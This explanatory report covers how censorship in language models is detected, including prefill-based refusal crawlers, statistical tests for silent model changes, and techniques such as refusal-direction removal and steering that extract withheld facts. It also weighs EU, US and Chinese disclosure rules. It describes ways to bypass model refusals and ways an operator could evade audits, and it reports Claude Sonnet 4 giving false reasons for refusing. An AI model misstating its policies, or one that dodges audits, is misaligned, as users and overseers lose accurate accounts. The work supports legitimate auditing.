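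The crawler was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Direct questions failed to reveal the model's Chinese political restrictions, but the crawler found refusals on subjects including Taiwan, human rights, protests, COVID-19 and censorship itself. Llama 3.3, the Meta model that DeepSeek built this one from, refused none of them, so the restrictions almost certainly came from DeepSeek's additional training.

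Rager and colleagues also used the crawler to test DeepSeek-R1-70B after the American company Perplexity had retrained it to remove its censorship. They found no political refusals in the full version, but they found refusals in ten groups of political topics in a compressed version that stored each weight in 8 bits. Perplexity had missed these refusals. It had tested the full version, on a fixed set of questions, but was serving customers the compressed one. It fixed the problem by April 2025. A test of published weights can therefore give the wrong result for the service that people use.

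The crawler detects only refusals, so it would find nothing in a model that always answers with the approved narrative. It is also likely to miss a subject that the model avoids but doesn't associate with anything sensitive. It works only if the service allows prefilling. When Rager and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's API allowed it, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

### Detecting a silent change

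A company can alter a model without telling anyone, so an audit may be out of date within days. Several statistical tests can detect such changes by comparing new answers with a stored sample or with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character. They then calculate

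D = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If a service always used to answer "cat" and now always answers "car", the similarity is 3 within each sample and 2 between them, so D = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the samples many times, recalculating D each time, to find out how large a value could arise by chance.

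The test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and detected the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles, so ordinary fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes answers on others.

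Later tests cost less to run or detect smaller changes. Some services report the probability of each token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses these probabilities to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the first token of the answer. It uses very short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. With randomness set to the minimum, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so a token that used to appear about half the time disappears.

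Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days, using at most five such prompts and three answers to each per day. They found lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes, which replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so 50 answers to each of five questions were enough to distinguish almost any two of 16 current models, usually for less than five cents. But changing the system prompt can also change the result. When a system prompt told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly or in lower case, the test reported a difference at least 99% of the time, although the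 model was the same.

### Steering confined to one subject

These experiments covered fine-tuning, compression, replaced models and altered settings, but not steering. Whether the tests would catch steering depends on how the operator applies it.

Always-on steering changes the activations for every prompt, so it would probably break some of Chauvin and colleagues' ties or shift the model's preference for one colour over another. A new line in the system prompt forbidding a subject might also change the model's answers about colours, since the model reads it before every question.

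Conditional steering, by contrast, acts only on prompts that meet its condition. The answers about colours keep the same probabilities as before, so collecting more of them can't reveal the change. For the same reason, such a test can't detect a filter that acts on only one subject. Miao and colleagues define "no difference" as no difference on the prompts in the test, so a service could pass honestly while censoring its answers to all other prompts.

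The test has to include the forbidden subject, but one good question may be enough. Miao and colleagues calculate a p-value for each question, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. They then combine the J values:

T = (1/J) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

A question with p = 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with p = 0.0001 adds about 3,183. Suppose a test has 100 questions, including a yes-or-no question about whether soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989. If that question has p = 0.0001 and all the others have p = 0.5, T is about 32 and the overall p-value is about 0.01, which counts as a change at the usual 5% threshold. Because the method treats any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001, one affected question would no longer be enough in a test with more than about 500 questions.

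An operator could avoid detection by sending suspected test questions to the unaltered model. Requests for a random colour, repeated 50 times, are easy to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and sending each one only once. The test compares each answer with many from a reference model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The tester must run the reference model and read its token probabilities, so the method suits open-weight models but not closed ones.

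A positive result doesn't distinguish censorship from a routine update. To tell them apart, the tester can check whether answers changed more on political questions than on matched nonpolitical ones, and then read the answers. A restriction that was already in place when the tester collected the first sample won't appear as a change. To catch later restrictions, a tester would have to save answers on a wide range of subjects when a model is released, before anyone knows which subjects will become sensitive.

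## What can be recovered by opening the model

A tester who can only send a model questions has to judge it by its answers. Someone who has the weights can also change how the model runs, read its activations and compare its weights with another model's. Auditors do this to find out what a model withholds, and other people use much the same techniques to get the withheld information.

### Getting censored models to state the facts

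Casademunt and colleagues tested how well different methods recover political and historical facts that Chinese models withhold. They started with 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer each question five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to 0, so the selection favoured questions that the model answers falsely over ones it refuses. The results don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers in general.

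The researchers took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts for the 90 questions.

Each method then produced ten answers to each question. The table counts a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The remaining facts never came up. The smaller model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which also handles images.

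| Method | 32B: recovered (%) | 32B: contradicted (%) | 8B: recovered (%) | 8B: contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Prefilling the answer | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Prefilling the user's next message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Continuing plain text, without the chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
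| Earlier truthful answers in the conversation | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

None of the examples or training data concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the models themselves. The clearest case is the smaller model, which gave about a quarter of the facts in ten attempts before it was fine-tuned on honest answers to unrelated questions, and nearly three quarters afterward.

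Asking repeatedly also recovers more facts. A single answer from the larger model contained 44.9% of the facts on average, and ten answers together contained 68.8%. But 36.6% of answers contained at least one false statement, and a user who doesn't already know the facts can't easily tell which answers to believe. No method eliminated false statements. Continuing plain text had the lowest rate on the larger model, but 16.9% of its answers still contained one, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

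Removing the refusal direction worked well on the larger model and much less well on the smaller one. The smaller model almost stopped refusing, but its answers still contradicted 38% of the facts. An edit that stops a model from refusing may therefore do little to correct its false answers. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the direction would have worked far better on questions the model always refuses, but their selection of questions mostly left these out.

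Some of the methods seem to weaken the restriction rather than make the model more honest. Filling the conversation with ordinary exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also improved the answers, and so did fine-tuning on a standard collection of chat examples. The restriction may be tied to the situation in which the model learned it, a single question in the usual chat format. But fine-tuning on the same chat examples with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less honest.

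The two most practical methods also worked on much larger models. Having the model continue plain text raised the share of recovered facts from 26% to 87% in DeepSeek-R1, from 41% to 92% in MiniMax-M2.5, and from 40% to 81% in Qwen3.5-397B. Putting truthful answers earlier in the conversation raised it to 92%, 87% and 67%, respectively. For both methods, the tester only needs to control the input text, without reading or changing anything inside the model. A downloaded copy always allows this control, but a company's service may not.

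### Censored models as judges of their own answers

An auditor who doesn't know the facts could still use a method that flags probable falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and 8.3% of its truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't have the same restrictions, did only slightly better, with 89.8% and 6.1%. The smaller Qwen3 model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers but also 29% of its truthful ones.

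How the researchers asked made a big difference. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes for 20.5% of the untruthful answers and 51.6% of the truthful ones, which is worse than guessing.

These rates would be less impressive in an ordinary audit. If 100 of 1,000 answers were untruthful, an auditor would get 81 correct flags and 75 false alarms at the larger model's rates. The researchers also left out partly right answers, which are harder to judge.

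The researchers also tried probes, which take less compute because the model doesn't have to generate text. They trained each probe on pairs of identical answers, one following an instruction to be factual and the other an instruction to be false. In the smaller model, the probe flagged 68.7% of the untruthful answers and 3.2% of the truthful ones. In the larger model, it flagged 85.7% of the untruthful answers and 43% of the truthful ones. The threshold had been set so the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary chat answers, so the larger model's probe probably responds to sensitive subjects as well as to falsehood.

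### Models trained to keep a secret

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what the company trained Qwen3 to withhold, so researchers can't check whether they have found all of it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting the secrets themselves. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow coded instructions in the prompt, and a third to give advice suited to a user of a particular gender. All three denied having the information when asked. To test each method of extracting the secret, the researchers had a smaller model try to guess it from an answer and whatever the method had revealed.

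Prefilling, in which the researchers began either the model's answer or the user's next message, was the most effective method. Both versions succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. With real censorship, however, Casademunt and colleagues found that prefilling the user's message recovered fewer facts than doing nothing. So a method that uncovers planted secrets may not work on restrictions a company trained in for its own purposes.

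Cywiński and colleagues also looked for the secrets in the activations. A model's last step turns an activation into probabilities for the next word. One technique, the logit lens, applies that step to a middle layer, which can reveal words the model represents on the way to its answer but doesn't write. The logit lens improved the guesses, but less than prefilling did.

The activations were least useful when the model refused a direct question, because a model can refuse without using the secret. They were more useful on ordinary requests that the secret helped to answer. If censorship works similarly, an inspector may learn more from the activations behind a long answer that repeats the approved narrative about 1989 than from those behind a stock refusal.

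An earlier version of the experiment made these techniques look better than they are. The researchers had trained the secret-word models on a small set of examples that all concerned the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed much of the techniques' advantage. A commercial model learns its restrictions among millions of other examples, so its traces are probably fainter still.

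### Uncensored releases

Several companies have published uncensored versions of Chinese models. The best known is Perplexity's *R1 1776*, a retrained DeepSeek-R1 released on February 18, 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human and AI judges, and reported that the model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

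Rager and colleagues found refusals in a compressed version of the retrained model, which suggests that the retraining was less thorough than it seemed. Compression only rounds the weights, without further training. If rounding can bring refusals back, the retraining probably suppressed the restriction instead of removing it.

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) reports a model without political refusals but with the usual safety restrictions, made without new training data. It also reports "identical behavior" on prompts that were never censored. That claim may be too strong, because when García-Ferrero and colleagues steered the same Qwen model away from political refusals, its score on an engineering test fell by nine points.

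Three later releases, all based on Qwen models, come with measurements:

| Modified model | Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI's Qwen3.8-27B | Edit to the weights | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder-30B | Unlearning | 500 questions written by Hirundo | 46.6% censored, biased or propaganda | 4.0% |
| Nous Research's Arete-27B | Further training with a teacher model | 803 prompts written by Nous Research | 22% propaganda | 0.9% |

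The company that published each model also measured it. Interpretic AI's figures imply that censored answers fell from 98 to 4. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one. Frank's edited Qwen3-8B, for example, stopped refusing but named the wrong battles.

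Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) is more informative because the company released its questions, scoring rules and training data. It started from the same Qwen3.8-27B as Interpretic AI but found propaganda in only 22% of the original model's answers. The two figures measure different things, because Nous Research counted an answer only if it adopted the Chinese state's account and the AI judge could quote the phrase that did so. This excludes refusals and omissions. Nous Research also took its material from English-language sources, whereas Interpretic AI asked its questions in Chinese.

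Nous Research also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on whether it contained two to four required facts, with 0 for any answer that contradicted one. The average rose from 2.32 for Qwen to 2.98 for Arete. Google's Gemma 4, which produced almost no propaganda, scored only 2.58, so Qwen probably omitted many of the facts for ordinary reasons, such as brevity or lack of knowledge. Some of Arete's improvement may also be new knowledge, because it learned from a teacher model that scored 3.96. The test can't separate facts Qwen had withheld from facts the teacher supplied.

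Arete's stated aim is to "reinforce Western values" as well as to remove a restriction. The test checks for the Chinese government's narrative, so it would not detect a slant in the other direction.

### Comparing two models' internal features

An auditor can learn about a restriction that people have already noticed from an uncensored release. To find restrictions that nobody has noticed, researchers can compare a new model's internals with those of a model from another company. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

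Their method builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and f, which is zero for most features at any moment, measures how active the feature is. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, so every feature i has a direction dᵢᴬ in model A and a direction dᵢᴮ in model B. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature:

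R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

R is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and close to 1 if only A uses it. For example, lengths of 3 and 1 give R = 0.75.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the differences an auditor wants, because training favors features that help reconstruct both models' activations over features that help with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into shared features, features for A only and features for B only. They fixed each exclusive feature's direction in the other model at zero, so its R is exactly 1 or 0. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million tokens of general web text and chat, not on a collection of political questions.

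Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the feature made Qwen write propaganda, and steering away from it made the answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, the feature strongly affected how closely Qwen followed the Party's positions, but its translated version had almost no effect on Llama. The crosscoder also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of China's foreign lending. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

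The main Party feature appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder, including when they made its exclusive sections smaller. The narrower features appeared in about two out of three runs, so an auditor who ran the method once could miss them. The researchers also found a Party feature in a DeepSeek model when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, so this isn't independent confirmation.

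Jiralerspong and Bricken's search was partly guided. They already expected political features from earlier research, and they used automatic descriptions to pick out features that looked concerning. They had not expected to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyrighted text, so it is better evidence that the method can find unknown restrictions.

Most of the features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. An exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Party's positions without a matching direction for them. The method also doesn't show whether a developer trained the feature in deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

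The method has trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, although that comparison would show most directly what a developer added. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) makes this comparison with a crosscoder to find side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. It trains the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to either task, then measures how strongly each feature belongs to the model before or after the change.

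### Reading changes from the weights

When a developer publishes a model both before and after fine-tuning, an inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by how much they contribute to it. They kept the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer and ran the model on ordinary conversations to find the normal range of activations along each direction. They then flagged any text whose activations fell outside that range.

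In three models that had undergone unlearning, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of the queries about the erased subjects, depending on the model. Steering with the same directions sometimes restored part of the erased knowledge. Unlearning can therefore draw an inspector's attention to the erased subject.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the directions in ordinary published versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They found signs that developers had focused on mathematics, emoji, prompts for an image generator and Chinese ideological content, the last presumably in Qwen. The method requires the earlier version of the model but not the training data. Without the earlier version, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

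Ablating a direction v in the weights leaves an even clearer trace. Because each edited matrix is W' = (I − vvᵀ)W, the difference is

ΔW = −vvᵀW.

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of v, so an inspector who has the original can read off the direction that the censor removed. The edit is detectable in principle even without the original, because

vᵀW' = vᵀW − (vᵀv)vᵀW = 0.

None of the edited matrices can add anything along the removed direction v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the original matrix W is the identity, the first column of the edited matrix W' is (0.64, −0.48), and 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. Normal training is very unlikely to produce a direction along which every layer's output is exactly zero, so finding one suggests that the model was edited. Rounding or further training would make the zeros only approximate, and an inspector who found v would still have to work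 out what it represents. Someone with the original model could do this by comparing the two models' answers.

A censor could also use knowledge editing to change one fact at a time. The technique is meant for updating a model when the world changes, such as by replacing "Olaf Scholz" with "Friedrich Merz" as chancellor of Germany, but it can just as easily replace a true statement with a false one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to detect such edits from a model's activations and output probabilities, but the inspector had to supply a list of suspect facts.

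In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of edits, each to one weight matrix, and trained the rest of the model to output the planted answer when given only the edited matrix. On new edits, this method identified the planted answer 99.4% of the time in the older GPT2-XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy fell by a few points in the newer models when the edit concerned a kind of fact that was not in the training set.

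Undoing an edit was harder. An edit makes the planted answer unusually prominent in the matrix, so Youssef and colleagues deleted the matrix's largest components. This restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5. In GPT2-XL the edit was almost identical to the largest component, while in the newer models it was spread over several. The main experiments planted one fact at a time. The tracing method works by recovering a planted answer, and a model trained to leave something out may not contain one.

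Language models may eventually make it easier to inspect a model's internals. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes research in which GPT-6 Astra fixed a fault in a small Qwen model by editing 0.016% of its weights. Critics dispute how much of this came from reading the weights directly.

### Where inspection fails

An inspector can recover nothing about a subject that a developer filtered out of the training data or erased thoroughly, and may be unable to tell whether the facts are missing or well hidden. The recovered shares in Casademunt and colleagues' table are therefore minimums for what each model contains. The best method recovered 73% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B, and the rest may be hidden or missing. Subtracting weights doesn't help with filtered data, because the subject is also missing from the earlier version of the model.

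Steering that a company applies only on its own servers does not change the weights it publishes, so the difference ΔW is zero. Tests from outside might still reveal a restriction, but to find the steering itself, an inspector would need access to the running system, including the software that changes the activations.

If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't use any method that requires reading or editing them. Cywiński and colleagues note that external auditors generally see only a model's inputs and outputs before release. Inspection is therefore hardest for closed models, whose users also can't remove the restrictions themselves, as users of open-weight models can. A censor who knows which audits to expect may also adapt a model to pass them.

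## What disclosure rules require and what they could add

People who can't inspect a model depend on what the companies behind it disclose. As of December 2026, neither the EU's main digital laws nor the US federal purchasing rules require a company to tell the public which subjects its model withholds. Regulators and government buyers can get some of this information, mostly by asking for it.

### The EU's AI Act

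Article 53 is the AI Act's main provision on general-purpose models. It requires developers to keep documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated a model, and to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the wording in force since amendments in July 2026. The AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since August 2, 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

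Companies that build products on the model get the shorter set of facts listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, including the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the licence, and where the training data came from and how the developer curated it. The list has no entry for subjects that the model refuses or avoids. A developer who filtered the Tiananmen crackdown out of the training data might have to mention the filter under curation, but one who trained the model to avoid the subject could probably describe the training examples in general terms. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which needn't name what the developer left out.

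Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses "systemic risk". A model counts as posing such a risk if, for example, its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, is more specific. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, including the system prompt and "topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). But Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that the measure covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories send the description to the AI Office as part of a report on those risks.

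Chan argues that signatories therefore need to include only behaviour that significantly affects systemic risks. On this reading, a developer would have to disclose that its model refuses requests about bomb-making, but could leave out that it refuses questions about a massacre. The measure's wording is broader, so the AI Office could ask for more, perhaps by arguing that political omissions manipulate users. Even then, the measure covers refusals, so it would not apply when a model gives an approved narrative instead of refusing.

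A company that steers a model developed by someone else probably has none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and steering uses almost none. Chan also thinks the code covers the system prompts of a signatory's own products but generally not those of other companies that use its model.

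### Whether the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot's answers

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) could be a good template for telling users when a model withholds an answer. In the text published by the Council of the EU, it requires a hosting service to give users clear and specific reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must state the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools, and how to appeal.

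It isn't settled whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores what users type and lets them create custom chatbots. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about how the act classifies even ordinary search engines.

Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 wouldn't cover most of its answers, because it applies to restrictions on "information provided by the recipient of the service" and the model writes the answers. OpenAI would have to give reasons to a user if it suspended their account over forbidden prompts or removed their custom chatbot. It would probably not have to tell a user why answers left out a forbidden subject.

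Other parts of the act may reveal more. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks to civic discourse and media pluralism, submit to independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers could use that access to study withheld subjects. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unclear whether the same duties apply to the chat function.

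The act also requires services to report each year how many orders they receive from authorities in EU member states. These counts wouldn't include an informal request, such as a phone call from a foreign embassy.

### Purchasing rules in the United States, and China's duties to users

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so disclosing a slant can make it acceptable.

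The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers, but none of these has to list withheld subjects.

Agencies may also ask for items on an optional list, which comes closer to covering internal suppression than anything in the EU rules. The list includes system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, any training done abroad, and changes that a reseller made to the model's output, with fine-tuning and filters given as examples of such changes. Steering isn't mentioned, but an agency could reasonably ask about it.

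Another optional item covers changes made to comply with regulation from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". If asked, a vendor would have to report suppressing a subject because Chinese rules required it, but this item wouldn't require the vendor to report doing so at the U.S. federal government's request. An informal request from any government might also fall outside this item, since a request isn't a regulation.

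The answers go to the agency, not the public. The budget office also advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where possible, so agencies will usually have to rely on the vendor's documents and tests. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

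China's 2023 Measures require providers to state publicly which users and purposes a service is meant for, and to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators during inspections. The Measures don't require a provider to tell a user that it has withheld an answer, or why. Providers must announce their rules for suspending users who enter forbidden material, but users can't look up which subjects are forbidden.

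### What companies publish voluntarily

Some developers publish more than the law requires. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more than 30 principles for how its models should behave, with examples and exceptions. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, and xAI publishes system prompts for Grok. Chan notes that the prompt for Grok 4's chat service included an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some loaded political questions, while the prompt for its API did not. A prompt published for one product therefore may not apply to another that uses the same model.

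xAI began publishing these prompts after hidden instructions had embarrassed it twice. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

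If the employee had used a steering vector in February, there would have been no instruction for Grok to repeat in its replies. The May change was easy to notice because it affected replies on every subject, which conditional steering could have avoided.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent a third episode. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI said a software update had reactivated outdated instructions for 16 hours. Users can't tell from a published prompt file whether the service is using it, or whether it is using other instructions as well.

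Voluntary reporting is weakest on government demands. Google, Meta and X publish information about government requests to remove posts or search results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, but no AI company appears to publish a comparable report on demands to change a model's answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) says it is unclear how AI companies deal with national laws that conflict with international human rights standards.

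### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Board based its recommendations on 13,524 answers from ten models. The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks criticizing authorities in the five countries with freer speech, compared with 34% for the five restrictive countries. The Board had switched off the cloud hosts' optional filters, so these refusals probably came from the models themselves.

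The models' explanations for refusing were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president and stated that it couldn't do so for "any political figure, regardless of country," but it made every flyer requested against Trump and King Charles. A model therefore can't be relied on to tell users why an answer is missing, because it may cite a policy that its developer never had.

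The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to updates after release. It also wants them to adopt public policies for demands that conflict with human rights, and to tell business and government customers, in a model's documentation, how they approach safety and risk. It says users should get a notice whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure, even informal, has influenced an answer. The notice should name the restriction and the country behind it. Meta began giving similar notices on its social networks in 2024, telling users when a government request had led to the removal of a post. AI companies are free to ignore the recommendations, and Engadget describes them as less detailed than those the Board often gives Meta.

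A notice on each answer would work better for filters and conditional steering than for trained-in censorship. Filters and conditional steering run when a prompt meets a condition, so the software can display a notice at the same time. A model trained to give an approved narrative has no such trigger, and nobody can say for certain whether the training changed a particular answer. A public list of affected subjects would be more practical for these models.

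### What a rule would have to cover

Suppose a Dutch company runs a homework assistant on another developer's open-weight model. The embassy of a country whose soldiers shot striking miners in 1998 privately asks the company to keep the shootings out of the assistant's answers. The company adds conditional steering, and the assistant still describes the strike but no longer mentions the deaths. The weights and system prompt stay the same, and the model doesn't refuse any questions. Nobody has yet demonstrated steering this precise, though García-Ferrero and colleagues think steering could make a model omit information.

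None of the EU duties described above would clearly require the company to reveal the change. If an American agency bought the assistant, it could ask about modifications by the vendor, but the company might not have to name the embassy. A rule that covered this case would need at least five entries. The figures in the table are invented.

| Entry | Useful answer | Answer that hides the change |
|---|---|---|
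| Subject | The army's shooting of striking miners in 1998 | Sensitive historical content |
| Method | Activation steering on prompts about the strike; not in the published weights | Safety measures |
| Who asked | The country's embassy, informally | Applicable requirements |
| Date | In use since May 4 | Updated regularly |
| Effect | Share of answers about the strike that mention the deaths fell from 82% to 3%; refusals stayed at 0% | No increase in refusals |

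The subject has to be specific enough for someone to test. The company should also test neighbouring subjects, such as other strikes or the same country's army, because steering often affects more than its target.

Knowing the method helps testers decide where to look. In this case, they would learn that a downloaded copy of the model still mentions the deaths, so they could compare its answers with the assistant's. If the rule listed only filters, prompts and fine-tuning, the company could avoid reporting by using steering instead. A safer rule would cover any deliberate change that makes answers on a subject less complete, and would require companies to report the method separately.

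Outsiders can hardly check who asked for the change, since only the embassy and the company may know. The entry should cover informal requests and changes the company makes on its own initiative, so that a company can't avoid disclosure by saying nobody ordered the change. Penalties for false entries and protection for employees who report them would help keep the entries accurate.

A teacher who knows when a model was edited can tell which saved answers to distrust, and a tester can compare answers from before and after the edit. The edit's effect matters most to users. The disclosure has to cover omissions as well as refusals, because a company that reported only refusals could truthfully write "no change" even if the model had started leaving information out.

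Each company that can alter the answers would have to report its own changes. The Dutch company can't describe what the original developer did in training, and the developer may never hear from the embassy.

Nobody requests some kinds of withholding, and they have no date. If a model learned a government's account from state media, for example, most of the entries would be blank. To detect such withholding, companies or regulators would have to test models on subjects chosen by outsiders and publish the results without claiming to know the cause.

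### Checking a claim that nothing was changed

If the company instead declared that it served the published model unaltered, a checker could run the published weights with the same system prompt and settings, then compare the answers using the statistical tests described earlier, which need only ordinary access. For a stricter check, the company could reveal the random numbers it used to choose each word. The checker could then reproduce an unaltered answer almost exactly, apart from small rounding differences between chips, while a steered answer would soon diverge.

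Asking about the strike would reveal the steering for a few cents. A checker who didn't know the subject could take a random sample of real conversations. If a share q of the answers is affected, the chance that a sample of n answers contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q. If one answer in 100,000 concerns the strike, the checker needs about 300,000 answers. Recomputing them at 500 tokens each and $1 per million tokens would cost about $150, plus the cost of reading the prompts. Privacy is the harder problem, since users would have to let someone outside the company process their conversations. If the company picks the sample, it can leave out the affected answers.

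This comparison works only if the checker has the weights. For a closed model, the company could deposit a copy with a regulator or a trusted auditor, who would still need to know that customers use the same version.

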